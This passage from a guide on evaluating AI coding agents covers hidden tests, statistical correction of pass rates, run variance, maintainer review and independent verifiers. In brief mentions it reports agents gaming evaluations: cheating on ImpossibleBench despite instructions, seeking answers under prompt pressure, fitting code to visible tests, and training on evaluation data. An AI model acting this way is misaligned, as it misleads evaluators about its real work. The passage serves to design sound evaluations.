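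| New tests for each submission | 40% | Prevents fitting to old tests but takes ten sets |
| A final set used once | 2% | Takes a second set of tests |

The 2% figure depends on the two sets missing different mistakes. If half the wrong patches that pass the first set also pass the final one, the chance is 20%. The evaluator should therefore write the final set separately, preferably with another author, instead of splitting one set of similar tests in two.

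Limiting the agent to one submission is the right choice when the evaluator wants to measure what the agent can do alone. Someone who wants working software may prefer to give feedback. When Cuadron and Gupta told GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3 only that verification had failed, the models repaired about 30% of their failed requests on the first attempt and 54–59% within eight. Telling the models one time which tests had failed helped about as much as telling them three times only that verification had failed.

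Some of those repairs may have been lucky, since the same tests were used to reject the work and to judge the repair. Repairs made after a single message seem mostly sound, because later requests built on them failed no more often than requests built on code that had passed its checks. Luck matters more over eight rounds, where seven further tries with a 5% chance each would alone raise a 30% success rate to about 51%. An evaluator who gives feedback should base it on one set of tests and make the final decision with another, whose results the agent doesn't see while it can still revise its work.

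### What to tell the agent

The evaluator has to decide whether to tell the agent that hidden tests exist. Telling it may keep it from treating the visible tests as the whole job. It may also lead the agent to guess what the hidden tests contain and add code for every possibility, as some agents in *ImpossibleBench* seem to have done. One prompt in *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* warns of hidden tests and says that passing the visible ones isn't enough. The researchers used it for only one model on one benchmark, so their results don't show whether the warning helps.

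Hiding the existence of the tests probably achieves little with strong models. In the Django task, GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that hidden tests would check the new behaviour. Cuadron and Gupta tell agents that someone will verify the work after submission but give no details of the tests. That seems sensible, since it is true and doesn't give the agent specific tests to target.

The evaluator should also state what the agent may use. Reading a project's history or searching the web is normal work unless the instructions forbid it. Pressure in the prompt also matters. Jain reports that the model tried to find the answer more often when Cursor told it to keep working without stopping. Clear rules make a breach easier to judge, but they can't replace isolation, because GPT-5 cheated in *ImpossibleBench* despite strict instructions.

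The evaluator has to tell the agent all the requirements, even though the tests stay hidden. An agent could meet a hidden requirement only by guessing, remembering the project's real fix or finding a leak. The test would then favour contaminated agents, which it was supposed to guard against.

Cuadron and Gupta had language models write each task statement from the hidden tests, naming every function the tests call but never mentioning the tests. This makes the tests fairer but also limits the statement to behaviour the tests check, so the agent can infer what will count. A statement written from the user's needs avoids this, but someone must then check that it covers everything the tests require. Showing the agent the tests from earlier requests still raised scores, which Cuadron and Gupta attribute partly to names and conventions that the next request's tests relied on. An evaluator who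 sees a similar rise should check whether the task statement omits something the agent needs.

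## Reading the results and deciding what to accept

Suppose an agent attempts 500 bug fixes and 350 of its patches pass the hidden tests. The pass rate is 70%, but some of the passing patches are wrong and some of the failing ones are correct. An evaluator who knows how often each kind of error occurs can estimate how many of the 500 patches are correct.

### From a pass rate to a share of correct work

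Let t be the share of patches that are correct. If the tests accept a correct patch with probability a and a wrong one with probability b, the pass rate is

p = a × t + b × (1 − t)

Solving for t gives

t = (p − b) / (a − b)

With p = 0.70, a = 0.95 and b = 0.20, t is 0.50 / 0.75, or 0.67, so about 333 of the 500 patches are correct. The tests accept 317 of those and 33 of the 167 wrong ones, for a total of 350.

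Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for scores that a language model assigns, and the algebra is the same for a test suite. The result depends heavily on b, as the table shows for a pass rate of 70% and a = 0.95.

| Share of wrong patches that pass (b) | Estimated share correct (t) | Share of passing patches that are wrong |
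|---|---|---|
| 5% | 72% | 2% |
| 10% | 71% | 4% |
| 20% | 67% | 10% |
| 30% | 62% | 16% |
| 40% | 55% | 26% |
| 50% | 44% | 40% |

The first and last columns are easy to confuse. The studies of SWE-bench Verified estimated the last column, and their figure of at least one wrong patch in ten corresponds to a b of about 20% in this table.

A pass rate can also understate the share of correct work. If 95% of correct patches and 20% of incorrect ones pass (a = 0.95, b = 0.20), the pass rate is too high when fewer than 80% of patches are correct and too low when more than 80% are. For example, if an agent got 95% of its patches right, only about 91% would pass.

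### Estimating the error rates

To estimate a and b, the evaluator has people review a random sample of patches without showing them the test results. Suppose they judge 60 patches correct and 30 wrong. If 57 of the correct patches and 6 of the wrong ones passed the tests, a is 57/60 and b is 6/30, the values used above.

These estimates are uncertain too. Lee and colleagues give an approximate variance for t, which in this notation is

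[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − t)² × b(1 − b)/w + t² × a(1 − a)/c] / (a − b)²

Here n is the number of tested patches, and c and w are the numbers of reviewed patches that were correct and wrong. In the example, the 95% margin is about 10 points, compared with 4 for the raw pass rate. Testing more patches would barely reduce the margin, since most of the uncertainty comes from the 90 reviews.

A margin of 10 points is no better than the evaluator would get by ignoring the tests and reporting that reviewers approved 60 of 90 patches. The formula is mainly useful when a and b come from earlier work. If the reviewed patches come from the same 500, it is better to calculate the share of correct patches separately for those that passed the tests and those that failed. Of the 63 reviewed patches that passed, 57 were correct, and of the 27 that failed, 3 were correct. Weighting these shares by the pass and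 fail rates for all 500 patches gives 0.70 × 57/63 + 0.30 × 3/27, which is again 0.67, but with a margin of about 7 points.

Reviewing equal numbers of passing and failing patches is a natural way to divide reviewers' time. The weighted method still works on such a sample, but the first method goes wrong. Suppose 41 of 45 passing patches and 5 of 45 failing ones turn out to be correct. Calculated directly from this sample, a is 41/46 and b is 4/44, and the formula puts the share of correct work at 76% instead of 67%. The sample contains too many failing patches, which makes the tests seem better at catching wrong work than they are.

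Reusing one agent's error rates for another can reverse the comparison between them. Suppose agent A passes 70% of its tasks and agent B passes 72%. If b is 20% for A but 35% for B, perhaps because B shapes its code more closely to the visible tests, then A got 67% right and B only 62%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports such a reversal in real data, where a language model graded two other models' answers to biology questions. For one grader, a − b was 0.09 on one model's answers and 0.38 on the other's. Sharing error rates between the models produced a confident conclusion in the wrong direction. A small a − b also makes the correction unstable for a single agent. At 0.09, a one-point change in the pass rate moves the estimate by 11 points.

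Small review samples rarely settle a comparison. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) used 48 reviewed cases per condition to correct the difference between two experimental conditions. The corrected difference was 3 points, with an interval from −15 to +20.

### Passing once and passing every time

An agent's results also vary from one attempt to the next. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran twelve combinations of model, agent program and sampling setting ten times each on all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Within each combination, the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Setting the temperature to zero, which in theory makes a model's output repeatable, didn't remove the variation. In two runs on a Django task, the model wrote the same first 93 tokens (pieces of text), then searched a single file in one run and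 the whole directory in the other. The first run ended with a broken patch, and the second solved the task.

Two measures describe this variation. If an agent solves a task in c of m runs, the chances that k runs picked from those m include at least one success, or consist only of successes, are

pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(m, k)

where C(x, y) is the number of ways to choose y items from x. For a task solved in 8 of 10 runs, pass@5 is 100%, because only two runs failed, and pass^5 is 56/252, or 22%. The benchmark's figure is the average over its tasks.

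With one agent program, the model DeepSWE-preview solved an average of 34.4% of tasks per run. It solved 52.9% at least once in five runs and 15.5% in all five. If every task had the same 34.4% chance of success, those figures would be about 88% and 0.5%. The model therefore solves some tasks almost every time and others almost never. *AgentLens* (2026) found a similar split when it ran one set-up five times on 32 test cases. Fifteen passed every time, one failed every time, and the other 16 passed in some runs and failed in others.

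Which measure matters depends on how people will use the agent. It is passing every time if nobody will check each result, or passing at least once if someone can try several times and recognise the correct attempt.

*Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) measured the value of making several attempts at one task, which was to improve a program that predicts flight delays. The study ran each of six pairings of agent program and model 52 times and scored the results on a million flights that the agents never saw. When two pairings were compared using three runs of each, the weaker one scored better 28–44% of the time, and telling them apart reliably would have taken roughly 39 to 113 runs each. But keeping the best of three attempts, chosen on data the agents could use, reliably gave a better program than a single attempt.

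That strategy works only if the evaluator discards attempts that broke the rules before choosing. Ten of the 312 runs, including the seven with the highest scores, broke the task's data rules, for example by training on the evaluation data. The improvements were also partly specific to the year the agents had worked on. On flights from the following year, the programs kept only a third of their gain over the starting code.

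### Counting tasks, not runs

Running 100 tasks three times produces 300 results, but not 300 independent ones. An agent that fails a task once is likely to fail it again. The evaluator should therefore average the runs for each task first, then calculate the interval from the spread of those N averages:

margin = 1.96 × (standard deviation of the task averages) / √N

Treating repeated attempts at the same task as independent can make the margin of error too small. In *SWE Atlas*, Raghavendra and colleagues report that GPT-5.4 in Codex passed 43.5% of attempts, with a margin of 3.3 points. They calculated that margin as if all of the roughly 850 attempts, three at each of 284 tasks, were independent. If the three attempts at each task always had the same result, the margin would be 5.8 points. The true margin lies between the two, probably nearer 5.8, because the agent passed 29.2% of tasks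 all three times. If the attempts were independent and the agent had the same chance of passing every task, it would have done so on about 8% of tasks.

*BC-Bench* (2026) instead resamples its five complete runs. This is right for the narrower question of how much the score on these tasks would change if the agent ran again, and more runs would reduce that uncertainty. It doesn't cover the uncertainty from the choice of tasks, which only more tasks can reduce.

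If the evaluator also corrects for test errors, one simulation can account for uncertainty in both the sample of tasks and the tests' error rates. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) runs 10,000 rounds of such a simulation. Each round resamples scientific papers, keeping all the data from each paper together, then redraws the grader's error rates and repeats the correction. An evaluator can do the same with tasks in place of papers.

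To compare two agents, the evaluator should run both on the same tasks and calculate the interval from the difference on each task, so that a hard task counts against both. The evaluator should also check whether one task accounts for most of the lead. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a single run in which one agent led by 0.054, helped by an advantage of 0.300 on one task. With repeated runs, the lead fell to 0.0035 and the interval included zero. For overall scores on SWE-bench Verified, Bjarnason and colleagues estimate that detecting a two-point improvement takes about nine runs per agent, and a one-point improvement about 36.

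### What maintainers reject after the tests pass

Even a perfect estimate of how many patches work doesn't show how many a project would accept. METR's *Research Update* (August 2025) compared the two on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the developers' hidden tests 38% of the time, plus or minus 19 percentage points. METR's staff reviewed 15 of the model's patches and judged that none could be merged without further work.

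Four of the 15 patches had passed the tests, and one of those four had a fault in its main function. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had documentation problems, and three had formatting or similar problems. METR estimated that patches that passed would take 26 minutes on average to make mergeable, while the original developers had needed 1.3 hours on average for the whole task. The estimate was a rough judgement about very few patches, and the reviewers didn't maintain the projects.

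METR (2026) addressed the last weakness by recruiting four active maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest. The maintainers reviewed 296 patches by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, for 95 SWE-bench Verified issues. METR didn't tell them whether a person or a model had written each patch. It did tell them that the patches had passed automated tests, and it asked them to ignore any lack of new tests, both of which probably favoured the agents.

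The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided the agents' acceptance rates by 0.68. The maintainers' acceptance rate was about 24 points below the test pass rate after this adjustment, and about 35 points below without it. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests.

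The adjustment is based on only 47 human patches, so the true acceptance rate for human patches could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%. METR's intervals leave out this uncertainty. The two published gaps imply that the agents' patches passed the tests about 58% of the time on average and that maintainers accepted about 23% of the agents' patches. Across the plausible range of human acceptance rates, the adjusted gap would be about 16 to 30 points, which is large even at the low end.

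It is less clear how far the result applies to current agents. The newest model in the study dates from 2025. The agents had only one attempt, whereas human developers usually revise their work after review. The maintainers couldn't run the projects' usual automatic checks, and they may have recognised some of the human patches. METR says better prompting might fix many of the problems, and it doesn't present the gap as a fixed limit on what agents can do.

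### Separating faults from style

A rejected patch may still work. Maintainers reject patches for clumsy code or for ignoring the project's conventions. They rejected 32% of the human-written patches, which suggests that their decisions depend partly on taste. On average, they rated the human-written patches 90% of the way to being mergeable.

METR also tried a looser standard, counting a patch as a success if the maintainer rated it more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. The agents still scored roughly half as high as they did on the tests. But the rating also includes style, so it can't show how many of the patches didn't work.

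The reasons for rejection are more useful. METR asked the maintainers whether each rejected patch didn't do the job, broke other code, or had poor code quality. All three problems occurred among patches that had passed. Compared with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 had many more patches whose only problem was code quality, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on quality. GPT-5 was considerably weaker on quality than the Claude models.

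Reviewers should therefore judge separately whether each patch does what the task required without breaking anything and whether they would merge it as it is. An evaluator who wants to know how much of the work functions should use the first judgment to estimate a and b. The second indicates how much work remains for people. Combining the two would count a badly named variable and lost data as the same kind of failure.

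### Checks by someone other than the builder

An agent's own tests are weak evidence for either question. Sion and April propose having a separate verifier do the checks. The verifier may be another agent, but it doesn't share the first agent's conversation or take instructions from that agent. Before coding starts, a person approves a document listing what must be demonstrated before release. For example, it might require that retrying a payment never creates a second transaction, with tests of repeated requests as the evidence.

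The verifier first writes tests from the specification without seeing the code, so the code can't influence its reading of the requirements. It then freezes those tests, reads the code, and adds tests aimed at mutants that the first tests didn't catch. If a test fails, the builder receives the input, the result and the requirement it violates, but not the test. The verifier doesn't repair the code, because it would then be judging its own work.

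In an experiment with 46 planted defects, a verifier using the same model as the builder, but in a fresh conversation, detected 95% of the defects on average. The builder's own tests detected 85%. The verifier did better on 11 defects, and the builder's tests did better on one. For example, the builder's tests never caught a defect that tied the protection against double payment to a login session instead of to the user. The builder had written that part correctly but hadn't tested it.

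GPT-5.5, a verifier from another company, detected only 85%. The experiment suggests that a fresh reading of the specification helps even when the model is the same. It doesn't rule out a benefit from using a different model, because it compared only one pair and GPT-5.5 may have been worse at the job.

Independent tests can also be wrong. All 15 finished programs were correct, but a rule that blocked release whenever any test failed would have blocked 14 of them. Most of these failures came from a fault in the researchers' test runner, which the builder had pointed out when it disputed the results. With that fault fixed, the rule would still have blocked eight. Counting only tests that pass on the reference implementation reduced this to two, but a team without a reference can't apply that filter. Because none of the finished programs was faulty, the experiment couldn't measure how many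 bad releases the rule would stop.

Sion and April therefore leave the decision to a person. Their proposed report marks each requirement as verified, partly verified, violated or not verified, and lists the evidence. It has no overall score, since nobody has established how to combine such different kinds of evidence into one number.

### Deciding on one piece of work

In the 500-patch example, a patch has a 67% chance of being correct before testing and a 90% chance after it passes. If better tests cut b from 20% to 5%, a pass raises the chance to 97%. A 10% chance that a passing patch is wrong may be acceptable for a prototype but not for code that handles payments, so the evaluator should set the required standard before seeing the results. The table gives a rule for cases where the evidence conflicts.

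| Result | What to check | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Visible tests pass, a hidden test fails | Whether the task statement requires what the test checks, and whether the test is stable | Reject if it does; otherwise set the test aside and review the patch |
| Hidden tests pass, mutants survive | Whether the task rules out each mutant's behaviour | Write tests that kill those mutants and run them on the patch before accepting it |
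| Tests pass, a reviewer finds a fault | Whether some valid input produces a wrong result | Reject if one does, and add it to the tests |
| Tests pass, a reviewer objects to the style | How long the repair would take | Repair it or send it back, but record that it works |
| Tests fail, a reviewer approves | The failing test, as in the first row | Accept only if the test is at fault and no other required check fails |

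OpenAI's audits showed that a hidden test can fail because the test itself is wrong. The evaluator should check a failed test against the task statement rather than the patch, because anyone who starts from a plausible patch can usually find a reason to excuse it. If the test matches the task statement, the agent can try again with a description of the failing case, and a separate set of tests should decide the final result.

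A surviving mutant shows that the tests would miss one particular fault, but it isn't evidence that the patch is wrong. One more test usually shows whether the patch has that fault. When writing a test would take too long, a reviewer can read the part of the patch that the mutant changes.

Disagreements between reviewers and tests are easiest to resolve with a concrete input. A reviewer who thinks the code mishandles an empty list can run it on one. If people disagree about whether the result is right, the task statement is ambiguous and the person who requested the work has to decide. Running the code on an input can't settle some objections, such as that a refactor left the old code in place or that nobody else can use a new library. For these, the reviewer should cite the requirement and the lines of code that violate it.

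The same rule applies to a test suite that the agent wrote. If a test fails on the reference solution, the evaluator needs to check it before discarding it, because the failure may come from a real bug in the reference solution.

### What to report

A reader needs the following to judge a result or repeat the evaluation:

- the source and number of the tasks, and any that the evaluator removed, with reasons
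- the versions of the model, the agent program and any grading model, and the limits on time, cost and network access
- the pass rates on visible and hidden tests, separately
- the number of runs per task, the average result, and the share of tasks solved every time
- a 95% interval that treats tasks as the units
- the estimates of a and b, the number of reviewed patches behind them, and the corrected share of correct work
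- how the evaluator made the mutants, how many the tests killed, and how many the evaluator excluded as equivalent
- the number of runs that broke the rules, and how the evaluator counted them
- the shares of reviewed patches that worked and that reviewers would merge, with the same figures for human patches if available
- any requirement that nobody checked
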